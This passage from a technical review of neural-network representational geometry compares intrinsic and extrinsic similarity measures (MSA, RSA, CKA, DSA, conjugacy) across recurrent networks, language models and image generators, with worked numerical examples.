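- Warping: The readout adds the two pairs. During the first recall, the network shrinks the circle for b to a tenth of its size, so the output points within 6 degrees of a. It then restores this circle and shrinks the other one.

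Realignment rotates activation space, so comparing the two shapes with MSA or the Procrustes distance cannot detect it. Detecting it requires examining the shape relative to the readout. Warping, by contrast, changes the metric from diag(1, 0.01) to diag(0.01, 1), and the MSA similarity between the two moments is only 0.01.

The trained network did both. Its torus formed as the angles arrived, remained stable during the delay, and contracted during recall along the angle that the network was not about to output, while the direction for the recalled angle aligned with the readout. This alignment followed the recall cue when the delay changed. The torus had regions of positive and negative Gaussian curvature, and its curvature became less uniform late in the trial.

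It is harder to tell how much each mechanism contributes. Pellegrino and Chadwick measure alignment by how much the output changes when an angle changes slightly. Doubling that angle's stretch in the hidden state doubles this measure even if nothing rotates. Dividing by the stretch would remove this effect, but the paper's formula does not include this step.

A related task has a simpler geometry. The network receives two numbers through the same input weights, waits, and reports which is larger. During the delay, the metric became a multiple of the identity matrix, so the network stored the numbers in perpendicular directions. Near the output, the metric approached a multiple of

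| | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 1 | −1 |
| Second number | −1 | 1 |

This matrix assigns length zero to a small, equal increase in both numbers. The state at that point represents only their difference, which is enough to determine the network's answer.

### Comparing dynamics

Early comparisons of recurrent networks used CKA and CCA, which were designed for static representations. One example is the 2019 study in which Maheswaranathan and colleagues grouped networks by architecture. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) points out that measures like CKA and CCA treat the activity as a static trace. They compare where the states lie but not the rule that moves the network from one state to the next.

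Ostrow and colleagues proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in 2023 to compare these rules. The method has three steps:

1. Combine each recorded state with several earlier ones. A linear rule can then approximate nonlinear dynamics better than it could from the current state alone.
2. For each network, fit a matrix that predicts the next combined state from the current one. Call the two matrices P and P′.
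3. Find the rotation or reflection C that minimises the size of P − CP′C⁻¹. What remains is the distance.

*Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) used DSA because it is meant to ignore differences in representational geometry, but the formula ignores them only partly. Suppose one network moves around a circle by 10 degrees per step, and another has the same timing but moves around an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. Applying the third step directly to their two-by-two transition matrices gives a distance of 0.19. The distance between the first network and one that moves around the same circle twice as fast is not much larger, at 0.25. A second version of DSA compares the eigenvalues of the matrices, which the stretching does not change, so it gives a distance of zero for the ellipse.

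The underlying standard is topological conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if a continuous map h, with a continuous inverse, matches the states of one to the states of the other and preserves how they change over time. Running the first system for any length of time and then applying h must give the same state as applying h first and then running the second system for the same length of time. Conjugate systems therefore have corresponding fixed points and cycles, and corresponding cycles have the same period.

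Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino show that conjugacy does not preserve geometry. Their example is the Van der Pol oscillator,

- dx₁/dt = x₂,
- dx₂/dt = μ(1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁,

which settles into a repeating cycle if μ is positive. They lift each state from the plane onto a paraboloid, a bowl-shaped surface that here opens downwards, with

- h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂, −α²(x₁² + x₂²)).

Each state on the paraboloid lies directly below or at its counterpart on the plane and moves in step with it, so the two systems are conjugate. But at distance r from the centre, h makes a small outward step √(1 + 4α⁴r²) times as long, while a small step around the centre keeps its length. With α = 1 and r = 2, the outward stretch is √17, or about 4.1. If the initial states are the input manifold, the MSA similarity for trajectories is 0.24 when they pass through this point. Any map from the plane to the paraboloid must distort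 lengths, because the paraboloid has a Gaussian curvature of 4α⁴ at its centre and the plane has none.

The paraboloid changes how the states are laid out but arguably not what the oscillator does. Here conjugacy seems the better standard. Another pair of systems gives the opposite answer. In both, x₁ increases at a rate of 1. In the first, x₂ changes at a rate of −x₂, so differences in x₂ shrink to 37% of their size in one unit of time. In the second, x₂ changes at a rate of +x₂, so the same differences grow 2.7-fold. The two systems are conjugate, with

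- h(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂e^(2x₁)).

If x₂ represents an input, one system discards it and the other amplifies it. This difference mattered in the task with a relevant and an irrelevant input, but conjugacy does not capture it. The map h can undo the compression because the states never settle or return, and either behavior would restrict how h could match them up. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino recommend methods based on conjugacy when the computation relies on fixed points or other attractors (sets of states to which activity converges). They argue that these methods are not enough when the computation happens before activity converges.

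Conjugacy can also be too strict for a short task. One network might store an angle perfectly on a ring of fixed states, while in another the angle drifts towards one of eight preferred values over thousands of time units. The two networks are not conjugate, but after a delay of 3.5 units they would have almost the same metric and give almost the same answers. Conjugacy is the more useful test when the question is whether a network could store the angle indefinitely.

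### Recurrent networks and state-space models

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared MSA with RSA and DSA on the task of recalling two angles. They trained standard recurrent networks and state-space models, whose units follow linear equations. Their state-space models had two blocks of these linear units with a tanh between them. Both kinds of model learned the task.

They first compared each model with itself at different times. Only the recurrent network kept a similar metric throughout the delay. They suggest this is because linear dynamics cannot form a ring or torus of attracting states. If one state of a linear system stays still without input, every multiple of it does too, so nothing pulls the state back to the right distance from the origin. Linear models can instead keep a memory by rotating and shearing the state, and shearing changes the metric.

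They then compared trained and untrained models of both kinds, using the metric that includes time:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| RSA | Separated the two trained architectures, but rated a trained recurrent network as equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models |
| DSA | More sensitive to architecture, but rated untrained recurrent networks as most similar to trained state-space models |
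| MSA | Grouped models of the same architecture across random seeds, and also separated trained from untrained models |

The RSA result is the clearest failure. An untrained state-space model cannot do the task, so a measure of computation should place it further from a trained recurrent network than it places a trained state-space model. The correct full ranking is less clear, because there is no agreed answer on whether a trained recurrent network computes more like its untrained version or more like a trained model of another architecture.

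The comparison is also small. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino do not give the number of seeds. They report rank correlations of 0.8 between MSA and each of the other two measures, and 0.4 between RSA and DSA. As with the rich and lazy networks, these values would fit a ranking of only four items, perhaps the four combinations of architecture and training. Two unrelated rankings of four items would have a correlation of at least 0.8 one time in six.

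Including time also causes a problem for MSA when networks settle. Suppose two networks approach the same ring of states, and their distances from it shrink as e^(−t) and e^(−2t). At t = 5, both have almost stopped and represent the angle almost identically. But the first is moving 74 times as fast as the second, so their MSA similarity is then only 0.013. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) favours comparing the rules of motion rather than static shapes, but in a case like this the motion no longer affects the memory. Comparing the metrics for the angles alone, as Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino did within each model, avoids the problem.

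From the equation for A, we can expect the two architectures to recall the angles differently, without relying on any similarity score. The recall cue is the same for all angles, so it cannot change how the first linear block of the state-space model stretches them. Only the second block can warp in response to the cue, because the slope of the tanh between the blocks depends on the state. In the recurrent network, every unit passes through tanh at every moment, so the cue can warp the whole representation directly.

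## Language models and image generators

The networks in the last two sections mostly had small input manifolds that researchers had built. In a language model, researchers usually study one concept at a time, such as the days of the week, and look for a shape in the activations from prompts that involve it. Finding a shape is descriptive evidence, so to learn whether the model uses it, they have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected.

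### Cosine similarity and distance along a curve

People who work with language models often compare two activation vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, without reference to any manifold. Modell and colleagues argue that this cosine can still reflect distance along a manifold. They treat a concept as a set of values with a distance between them. For dates, this could be the number of days between two dates, going the shorter way around the year. They make two assumptions:

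- Each value has its own direction in activation space, and the direction changes continuously with the value.
- For values close together, the cosine depends only on the distance d between them, through some function g(d²) that falls as d increases from zero.

The first assumption gives the concept and its representation the same topology. The second adds lengths:

1. The squared straight-line distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine.
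2. When d is small, the cosine is approximately 1 − cd² for some constant c, so the squared distance is approximately 2cd².
3. A small step of size d through the concept therefore has a length of √(2c) × d in activation space. Adding up small steps makes every path √(2c) times as long as the matching path through the concept.

The conclusion depends mainly on the requirement that g be the same for all values, which gives equal small steps the same length everywhere. On a smooth curve, the conclusion always holds if d is defined as length along the curve, so it is testable only when someone proposes a distance on other grounds.

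Modell and colleagues tried simple distances for three concepts. For dates, they took vectors from an OpenAI model that encodes short texts and estimated lengths along the shortest routes through neighbouring points. These lengths correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates. Distance around the colour wheel was only weakly plausible for colour names, and years needed the logarithmic scale described in the first section.

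The cosine can be a poor guide to distance for values that are far apart. Suppose a model represents the time of year, as an angle t, by

- (cos t, sin t, cos 3t, sin 3t)/√2.

This representation combines one circle with another that turns three times as fast. The cosine similarity of two dates separated by an angle Δ is (cos Δ + cos 3Δ)/2.

| Time between dates | Length along the curve | Cosine |
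|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | −0.25 |
| 4 months | 4.7 | 0.25 |
| 6 months | 7.0 | −1 |

Dates four months apart look more similar than dates two months apart, even though this curve satisfies both assumptions. In the real data, cosine similarity also stopped tracking the time between dates when they were far apart.

A simple distance fitted the text vectors only after Modell and colleagues reduced them to their first few principal components. The components they discarded often had clear structure too, so the fit describes a selected part of the representation. They also did not change any activations, so all of this evidence is descriptive.

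### A curve that counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters. It has to estimate how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits.

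Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations in an early layer for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six directions contain 95% of their variation. A single direction would be enough to recover the count approximately, since a linear fit to the activations predicts it with an R² of 0.985. The researchers give two reasons for the extra directions.

One reason is resolution. A curve can separate neighbouring counts while keeping all activations about the same size. On a straight line, the model would have to make the activations for large counts very large or place neighbouring counts too close together. Suppose each character turns a point on a circle of radius 1 by 2 degrees. Neighbouring counts are then 0.035 apart. If the model adds a second circle that turns by 10 degrees per character, and scales both so that the activations still have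 length 1, neighbouring counts are 0.126 apart. The curve is 3.6 times as long in the same space, so it has to bend more.

The drawback is the same as in the date example. The faster circle returns to its starting point every 36 characters, so counts 36 apart have a cosine of 0.65, while counts 18 apart have a cosine of −0.10. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in Haiku and call it ringing. They also produced it by simulating 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all others, and the points settled into a rippled curve.

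The other reason is that the model has to compare the count with the line width. It does this with attention heads, components that compare a vector from the current token with vectors from earlier tokens and copy information from those with a large dot product. If the count and the width each took up one dimension, their dot product would be proportional to count times width, which grows with both numbers and has no peak near the end of a line. If they lie on curves instead, a head can rotate one curve relative to the other so that the dot product peaks when a certain number of characters remain.

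On the single circle above, a head that turns the count by 16 degrees responds most strongly when eight characters remain, with a dot product of 1, but the dot product is still 0.96 when none remain. With both circles, the dot product when none remain falls to 0.57, so the extra bending makes the comparison more precise.

In Haiku, the vectors for a character count and the line width of the same value have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After one of these heads applies its weights, the cosine between a count and a slightly larger width is almost 1. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. The model combines several heads that respond at different distances from the end of the line. One of them gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the outputs of the others differ between the two cases.

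Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word move the activations in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, this boundary scores a true line break higher than a position without one 91% of the time.

These findings fall on both sides of the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic geometry:

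- **Intrinsic:** The counts form a one-dimensional curve. Features that represent larger counts respond over wider ranges, which suggests that neighbouring large counts are closer together along it, although Gurnee and colleagues do not report these lengths. The right angle between characters remaining and word length is also intrinsic, because it is the off-diagonal entry of G for those two variables.
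- **Extrinsic:** The ripples and the six dimensions describe how the curve sits in activation space. So does the alignment of the count curve with the width curve. Each curve could keep its own metric while the two lay at any angle to each other, but the attention head needs a particular angle.

The researchers also tested the count subspace causally. Removing its main directions greatly worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for a different count. Making this swap along only the six main directions changed whether the model broke the line.

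Both tests support the claim that Haiku uses positions in this subspace to count, but neither straightened the curve or changed its spacing while keeping the counts in order. The explanation for the bending therefore rests on the analysis of the attention weights, the geometric argument and the simulation.

### Moving activations along a manifold

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* tests whether the path that activations take between two values of a concept causally affects the model's behavior. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and gave it similar tasks for months, letters and ages. In a late layer, they averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a curve through the averages.

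They fitted a second curve to the square roots of the model's output probabilities. Straight-line distance between these square roots is proportional to the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the answer is Friday, the model gives most of the remaining probability to nearby days, so the outputs for the seven days also form a loop.

The researchers steered the model by replacing its activation with one of 50 points on a path between two answers and letting the model finish its computation. Along the fitted curve, the most likely answer moved through the days in order. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any day. The researchers scored each path by the total distance between its outputs and the output curve, so a lower score means more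 natural outputs.

| Task | Correlation with output distances: along the curve | Correlation with output distances: straight line | Steering score: along the curve | Steering score: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

They also worked backwards, choosing a path along the output curve and searching for activations that would produce it, starting from a straight line. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did. Their R² was 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. For ages, it was only 0.47, compared with 0.24.

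The steering comparison has a flaw. Steering along the curve changed only the 64 principal components in which the researchers had fitted it, while straight-line steering replaced the entire activation with an average, which also removed other information about the prompt. This may explain some of the difference in the scores. A straight path within the same 64 components would be a fairer control.

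The correlations are also easy to misread. For both columns, the researchers measured output distances along the output curve, so the second column compares an extrinsic distance with an intrinsic one. A fair extrinsic test would use straight-line distances in both spaces. High correlations are common between open curves whose points are in the same order. If one curve spaced the letters evenly and the other gradually doubled its spacing from first letter to last, the correlation would still be 0.99. A correlation of 0.99 would therefore have been weak evidence that the spacing matches, and the 0.999 for letters and ages is a closer match than it may look.

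Steering along the curve works because the path passes through activations that the model normally produces. Finding those activations requires knowing where the curve lies in activation space, which the metric alone does not determine. On an open curve, the metric also does not affect the choice of path. The experiment is good evidence that the curve's shape matters for control, but it does not test whether the model depends on lengths along the curve.

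The researchers extended the method to surfaces by assigning unrelated words to the points of a 5 × 5 grid and giving the model a random walk of 2,048 words. The model learned the grid from the prompt. Moving along one coordinate of the fitted surface changed the model's position on the grid in that direction and had little effect on its position in the other. Distances along the activation surface correlated with distances along the output surface at 0.99, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances.

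The largest contrast came from a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. The correlation was 0.99 along the activation curve and 0.06 along a straight line. But the researchers computed the "output" probabilities from each activation's distances to points on that curve, so the high correlation along the curve is partly a result of the method. The predicted frames are better evidence. They showed the car moving smoothly when the activations followed the curve, but blurred or ambiguously placed when they followed a straight line.

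Other work on steering also favours curved paths, though more for some concepts than others. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered activations that encode a normal distribution, aiming to move its mean from 300 to 500 while keeping its standard deviation at 100. Straight-line steering made the distribution much wider, while steering along the manifold roughly preserved its width. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) measured the ratio of distance along the manifold to straight-line distance and found that it depends strongly on the concept. Their nonlinear method had the greatest advantage where this ratio indicated strong distortion.

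Most of these methods need labelled examples to locate the curve. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) instead learn a metric on activation space and compute geodesics, without using average activations for each answer. Their method reliably reached the target answer on four arithmetic tasks, but only on those with fewer possible answers were its paths more natural than those of other methods.

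### Training a model's geometry directly

If a model's errors come from an imperfect shape of its representations, correcting the shape should correct the errors. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as "What month is four months after June?" To answer, the model adds 6 and 4, and a middle layer represents these numbers on several circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, the numbers 4 and 14 share a position.

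The original model was always right when the sum was at most 12, but its accuracy over all sums up to 96 was 36.3%. The researchers trained a small set of additional weights to move the average activation for each number towards an evenly spaced position on each circle. They gave the model no feedback on its answers and used only sums up to 24. Accuracy over all sums rose to 73.3%, slightly above the 71.9% from ordinary training on correct answers.

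The researchers then copied the improved positions on the circles from the trained model into the original one, but accuracy rose only to 37.3%. Copying the same number of random directions also had almost no effect. Accuracy recovered most of the improvement when they copied the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most. Training the circles had therefore changed other parts of the activations, and those changes accounted for most of the improvement.

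The researchers also trained the curve that represents character counts in Llama. The average error in placing line breaks fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training.

These results concern extrinsic geometry, because the training targets were positions. For the months, the researchers used a Procrustes fit to place the ideal circles near the existing activations, then penalised the distance from the targets. The experiment shows that a model can learn a task from such targets, and that a sharper shape and better answers can appear together even when the shape is not enough to produce the answers.

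### Comparing language models with each other

Several studies from 2026 report that different language models represent concepts in similar ways, but most of these studies use extrinsic measures. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, compared 23 models from six families. They recorded how the activations for about 1,000 words moved when the prompt asked about, for example, a word's typical situation or the feelings it evokes. They compared these movements across models using CKA and a measure of whether the movements span similar directions. A model's CKA similarity to the strongest model correlated at 0.78 with its score on a general knowledge test, but at only 0.31 with its size.

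*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) compares straight arrows between concepts, such as the one from "cat" to "dog", across models. After the best rigid alignment of two language models, matching arrows had an average cosine of 0.91. The relative positions of the concepts therefore agree strongly, but the cosine doesn't measure the paths between them.

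*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compares models with a colour space designed to match human perception. It uses CKA because the aim is to learn which colours are near each other rather than their exact distances. CKA is a reasonable choice for this, but it gives little weight to short distances, so a high score would not show that a model separates similar shades of green as well as it separates similar shades of red.

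In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) allow concepts to be curved manifolds and compare the manifolds they find across layers and models. Their score generalises the Rand index, which counts how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of items belongs together, so it compares proximity rather than lengths along the manifolds. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* does examine intrinsic properties, and reports smooth curvature profiles in six models from three families. But two models can have similar dimensions and curvature profiles even if they stretch the same inputs differently.

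Models can also be compared by their outputs. In *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, Picozzi (2026) gave ten models the same set of texts and measured, within each model, the distances between its next-token probabilities for different texts. The average rank correlation between two models' distances was 0.88, compared with 0.62 for distances between activations in a middle layer.

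Picozzi used the Fisher–Rao distance, the length of the shortest path under the Fisher metric. That path runs through the space of all possible distributions and can leave the set of distributions that the inputs produce, just as a straight line between two points on a rolled-up sheet can leave the sheet. The high agreement is also partly expected, because all ten models learned to predict similar text.

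Picozzi prefers to compare outputs because a linear change to a hidden layer can alter every distance between activations but leave the outputs unchanged, if the next layer reverses it. The same change would alter the layer's pullback metric, so the objection also applies to intrinsic comparisons of hidden layers.

None of these studies tests whether two language models stretch a matched set of inputs in the same way. MSA could test this, but not on days, years or character counts, because these form curves and MSA is uninformative on curves. The word grids are more suitable because they have two known coordinates and one could give the same random walks to several models.

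### Image generators

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino applied MSA to StableDiffusionXL, a diffusion model that generates images from text. It starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, using the prompt to guide each step. It works on a compressed version of the image, which another network decodes at the end.

Their input manifold is the surface they made by blending the encodings of four prompts. Each blend produces a distribution of images, because the starting noise is random. They therefore used the Fisher metric, which measures how easily one could detect a small change in the blend from the resulting images.

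Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino first compared the Fisher metrics at different times during generation. The geometry changed over time, and they plotted these changes as a path on a map where nearby points represent similar metrics. They then varied the guidance level γ from 1 (no guidance) to 8.5. Stronger guidance makes images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. As γ changed, the MSA similarity to the model without guidance changed systematically, and they suggest that this could help in choosing a guidance level.

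MSA ignores the most direct effect of guidance. At each step, the model computes one denoising direction for the prompt, d, and another for an empty prompt, d₀. In the usual form of guidance, it then moves in the direction

- d₀ + γ(d − d₀).

For a given noisy image, guidance therefore makes the difference between the directions for any two prompts γ times as large. In a single step, this multiplies the Fisher metric by γ², or about 72 when γ is 8.5. The factor is the same for all changes in the blend, so the MSA similarity stays at 1. The changes measured with MSA must arise over several steps, as guided images move to regions where the network responds differently to the prompts.

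The analysis shows that MSA scales to a large generative model, which Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino say was its main purpose. It does not test a mechanism. They had no independent evidence about which time steps or guidance levels involve similar computations, so they could not check whether the scores were correct. The metrics also describe the generated distributions, not the hidden layers of the denoising network, so they have the same limits as any output metric.

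## When the embedding matters and when neither geometry identifies the computation

Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights and adds the results. It doesn't measure lengths along the shape those activations form, so the shape's position in activation space matters. This counts against the case for intrinsic geometry, which holds that a layer's computation lies in how it stretches its inputs and that the position of the resulting shape is largely incidental.

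### Reading out a wound-up coordinate

The stretched plane and the cylinder wound k times both have the metric diag(k²π², 1), so their MSA similarity is 1. On the plane, a linear readout recovers x₁ exactly by dividing the first unit's activation by kπ. On the cylinder, the activations are (cos kπx₁, sin kπx₁, x₂). The best linear readout there explains much less of the variance in x₁. The following calculation, which is not in Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino's paper, assumes that the inputs are evenly spread:

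1. The readout is a weighted sum of the three units. The cosine is the same for x₁ and −x₁, and x₂ is independent of x₁, so neither correlates with x₁. Only the sine is useful.
2. The average of x₁ sin kπx₁ is 1/(kπ), with a sign that depends on whether k is odd or even.
3. The variance of x₁ is 1/3, and the variance of the sine is 1/2.
4. The share of variance explained is the squared covariance divided by the product of the variances, or (1/k²π²)/(1/6) = 6/(k²π²).

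| Turns k | Linear readout, plane | Linear readout, cylinder | Best possible readout, cylinder | Linear CKA between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

The fourth column allows any readout. With k turns, k different values of x₁ produce the same activations, and the best guess is their average, which explains 1/k² of the variance. So with two or more turns, most of the loss comes from merging inputs. The metric does not detect this merging, and no later layer can undo it.

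A fourth unit with an activation of 0.3x₁ separates the turns again. A linear readout can then recover x₁ from that unit alone, but with k = 3 and independent noise of standard deviation 0.02 in every unit, its typical error is 0.02/0.3, or about 0.067. The metric implies that an error of about 0.002 is possible, and a nonlinear readout can get close to this by using the fourth unit to find the turn and the circle to find the position within it. The metric therefore describes how precise a good readout can be, but how complicated that readout has to be depends on the embedding.

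A defender of intrinsic geometry can reply that most hidden layers feed into further nonlinear layers, which can unroll a sheet. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) treats the issue as a choice of which readouts to allow. A Swiss roll contains the same information as a plane if any readout is allowed, but less if only linear readouts are. The linear restriction is realistic for a network's last hidden layer, which usually has a linear readout. The embedding can also matter in earlier layers, as with the attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku that require the curves for character count and line width to lie at a particular angle.

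### What similar positions imply about decoding

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show that several position-based scores are averages over linear readouts. They assign a target value to each input and find the best readout weights for each layer, with a penalty on large weights, large readouts, or both. The similarity for that target is the dot product of the two layers' readouts. They average this similarity over random targets that are uncorrelated between inputs. After normalisation, the average equals linear CKA if the penalty applies only to the weights, and a version of CCA that uses squared correlations if it applies only to the size of the readout.

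The four arrows from the section on position-based measures show the difference. They lie on a circle in layer X and on an ellipse twice as long as it is wide in layer Y. With a penalty on the weights, a readout from layer X reproduces an east–west target and a north–south target equally strongly, while a readout from layer Y reproduces the east–west target four times as strongly as the north–south one. This imbalance lowers CKA to 0.86. With a penalty on the size of the readout, the imbalance disappears and the score is 1. Both targets can be decoded perfectly from either layer, so a CKA below 1 does not necessarily mean that one layer lacks information.

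A high score doesn't guarantee that every target is equally easy to decode from both representations either. In the earlier example of two single-unit layers with a CKA of 0.999, the second layer requires a readout weight ten times as large to separate the first two inputs by the same amount. Harvey and colleagues also derive the best and worst cases over all targets, which would reveal such exceptions. Their average is also limited because it uses random targets, which are unrelated for neighbouring inputs, while real tasks usually give neighbouring inputs similar targets.

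For the Procrustes distance, they prove bounds instead of an equality. If the distance between suitably normalised layers is small, the average difference between their readouts must also be small. A small average difference implies a small distance only if the two layers' tables of similarities differ in few directions. For example, at a Procrustes distance of 1 (the maximum is 1.41), the root-mean-square difference between readouts lies between 0.71 and 1.22 if the tables differ in two directions, but between 0.14 and 0.24 if they differ equally in 50.

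These results support using extrinsic measures to compare what a linear readout can extract across a whole set of inputs, whereas the estimation bounds for MSA concern small changes around one input. Neither result shows that the network uses the information, and Harvey and colleagues describe decoding accuracy as perhaps an imperfect proxy for function.

### Rescaling a unit

Another objection is that both intrinsic and extrinsic measures can change when the network's function does not. Suppose a layer has two ReLU units with activations x₁ and x₂, for inputs between 0 and 1. If we multiply the first unit's incoming weights by 10, its activation becomes 10x₁. Dividing its outgoing weight by 10 cancels the change, so the network computes exactly the same function. But the metric changes from the identity matrix to diag(100, 1), and the MSA distance between the two versions is 1 − √(1/100)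 = 0.9.

Position-based scores also change, except for CCA. If the inputs are evenly spread, linear CKA between the two versions is 0.71 and the scaled Procrustes distance is 0.63.

*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows that linear networks can compute the same function with different hidden-layer metrics. A network with input weights W₁ and readout weights W₂ has output W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, while the hidden layer's metric W₁ᵀW₁ becomes W₁ᵀQᵀQW₁. If the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, the weights can be chosen to give it any metric without changing the function.

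As a demonstration, they chose weights that made the hidden activations form the outline of an elephant while the network still solved its task perfectly. They also trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to classify handwritten digits, then reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants without changing the predicted class of any training image.

In further simulations, the weights of linear networks drifted at random among perfect solutions. When the hidden layer was free to change in this way, RSA scores between networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. How well a linear map predicted one hidden layer from another depended more on the type of solution than on whether their functions matched.

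### What noise and weight penalties settle

If the hidden units are noisy, the rescaling can change how much noise reaches the output. Suppose each unit has noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the first unit's outgoing weight was originally 1. After the rescaling, that unit's noise contributes a standard deviation of only 0.1 to the output instead of 1, so the metric diag(100, 1) describes a real gain in robustness. If the rescaling also multiplies the unit's noise by 10, there is no gain, and the Fisher metric, which divides by the noise variance, stays the same. Measuring the noise therefore resolves the ambiguity in a brain or a noisy artificial network, but not in a deterministic network, which has no hidden noise to measure.

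Braun and colleagues examined which kinds of noise would favour one hidden representation over another. Noise in the inputs does not, because its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁. Good performance on new data does not either. Noise in the weights does. On average, it increases the error by an amount that grows with

- ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains the inputs. The first term penalises large activations and the second penalises large readout weights. In a one-unit network where both terms start at 1, the tenfold rescaling raises the total from 2 to 100.01. The solutions that minimise this sum all have the same table of similarities between inputs, so their hidden representations differ only by a rotation or reflection.

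A penalty on the size of all weights, which is common in training, also leads to a unique table. For example, if a linear network has to multiply one input by 4 and leave another unchanged, the smallest weights that do this multiply the first input by 2 in each of its two layers. The hidden metric is then diag(4, 1). The two penalties generally lead to different tables for the same function, unless the inputs vary equally and independently in all directions. Two networks can therefore compute the same function but differ geometrically because they were trained with different penalties.

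Braun and colleagues tested these ideas by changing trained ReLU networks in ways that preserved their outputs. Without noise, rescaling units, duplicating units and adding units with no outgoing effect all left the test error unchanged. When the researchers added noise to the weights, the altered networks generally lost accuracy faster than the originals. They conclude that similar representations may reflect a shared computational advantage as well as a shared function.

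This reply supports intrinsic and extrinsic geometry equally, because it fixes the positions up to a rotation and therefore the metric on the observed inputs. It also depends on how a network was trained, and does not cover lazy networks, which mostly keep their large random starting weights.

The activation function can also limit the problem. Rescaling a tanh unit's incoming weights changes the shape of its response, because tanh(10x) is not 10 tanh(x), so a smaller outgoing weight cannot undo the change. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino compared rich and lazy learning in networks of tanh units, so this rescaling cannot explain their results. A tanh network can still contain units that add to the metric without affecting the output.

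The output metric avoids all these ambiguities, but only because it ignores how the hidden layers work.

### Different circuits with the same geometry

Pellegrino and Chadwick acknowledge that networks with different architectures can have the same metric. They leave open whether such networks perform different kinds of computation or perform the same kind in different ways.

Whether the embedding matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose one layer has activations (x₁, x₂) and another has (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂)/√2. They differ by a rotation and reflection, so they get a perfect similarity score from MSA, Procrustes, CKA and RSA with straight-line distances. But silencing the first unit removes x₁ from the first layer and a mixture of x₁ and x₂ from the second. This difference matters to someone tracing a circuit or removing a capability by deleting units, but not to someone who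 only wants to know what information the layers represent.

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, produced a difference of this kind through training. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits, 20 with ordinary training and 20 with an additional objective that pushed hidden units to specialise in particular digits. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%. They compared the networks with ordinarily trained ones, using the standard measures and a measure of how the units' response patterns are organised:

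| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Organisation of units | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on strongly blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The last two differences were statistically significant, but the first three were not. The specialised networks also relied on more class-specific groups of units. The difference in accuracy on blurred digits is small, but it shows that networks with similar scores on familiar inputs can behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Bertram and colleagues did not compute pullback metrics, so it is unknown whether MSA would have distinguished the networks, though it would not have done so if specialisation mainly rotated the activations.

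The reverse also happens when two networks share a hidden layer but use it differently. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) proves that RSA and CKA give a perfect score to two tasks that share all layers before the readout, even if the tasks use different sets of labels. MSA does too. A comparison of the whole computation has to include what happens after the layer.

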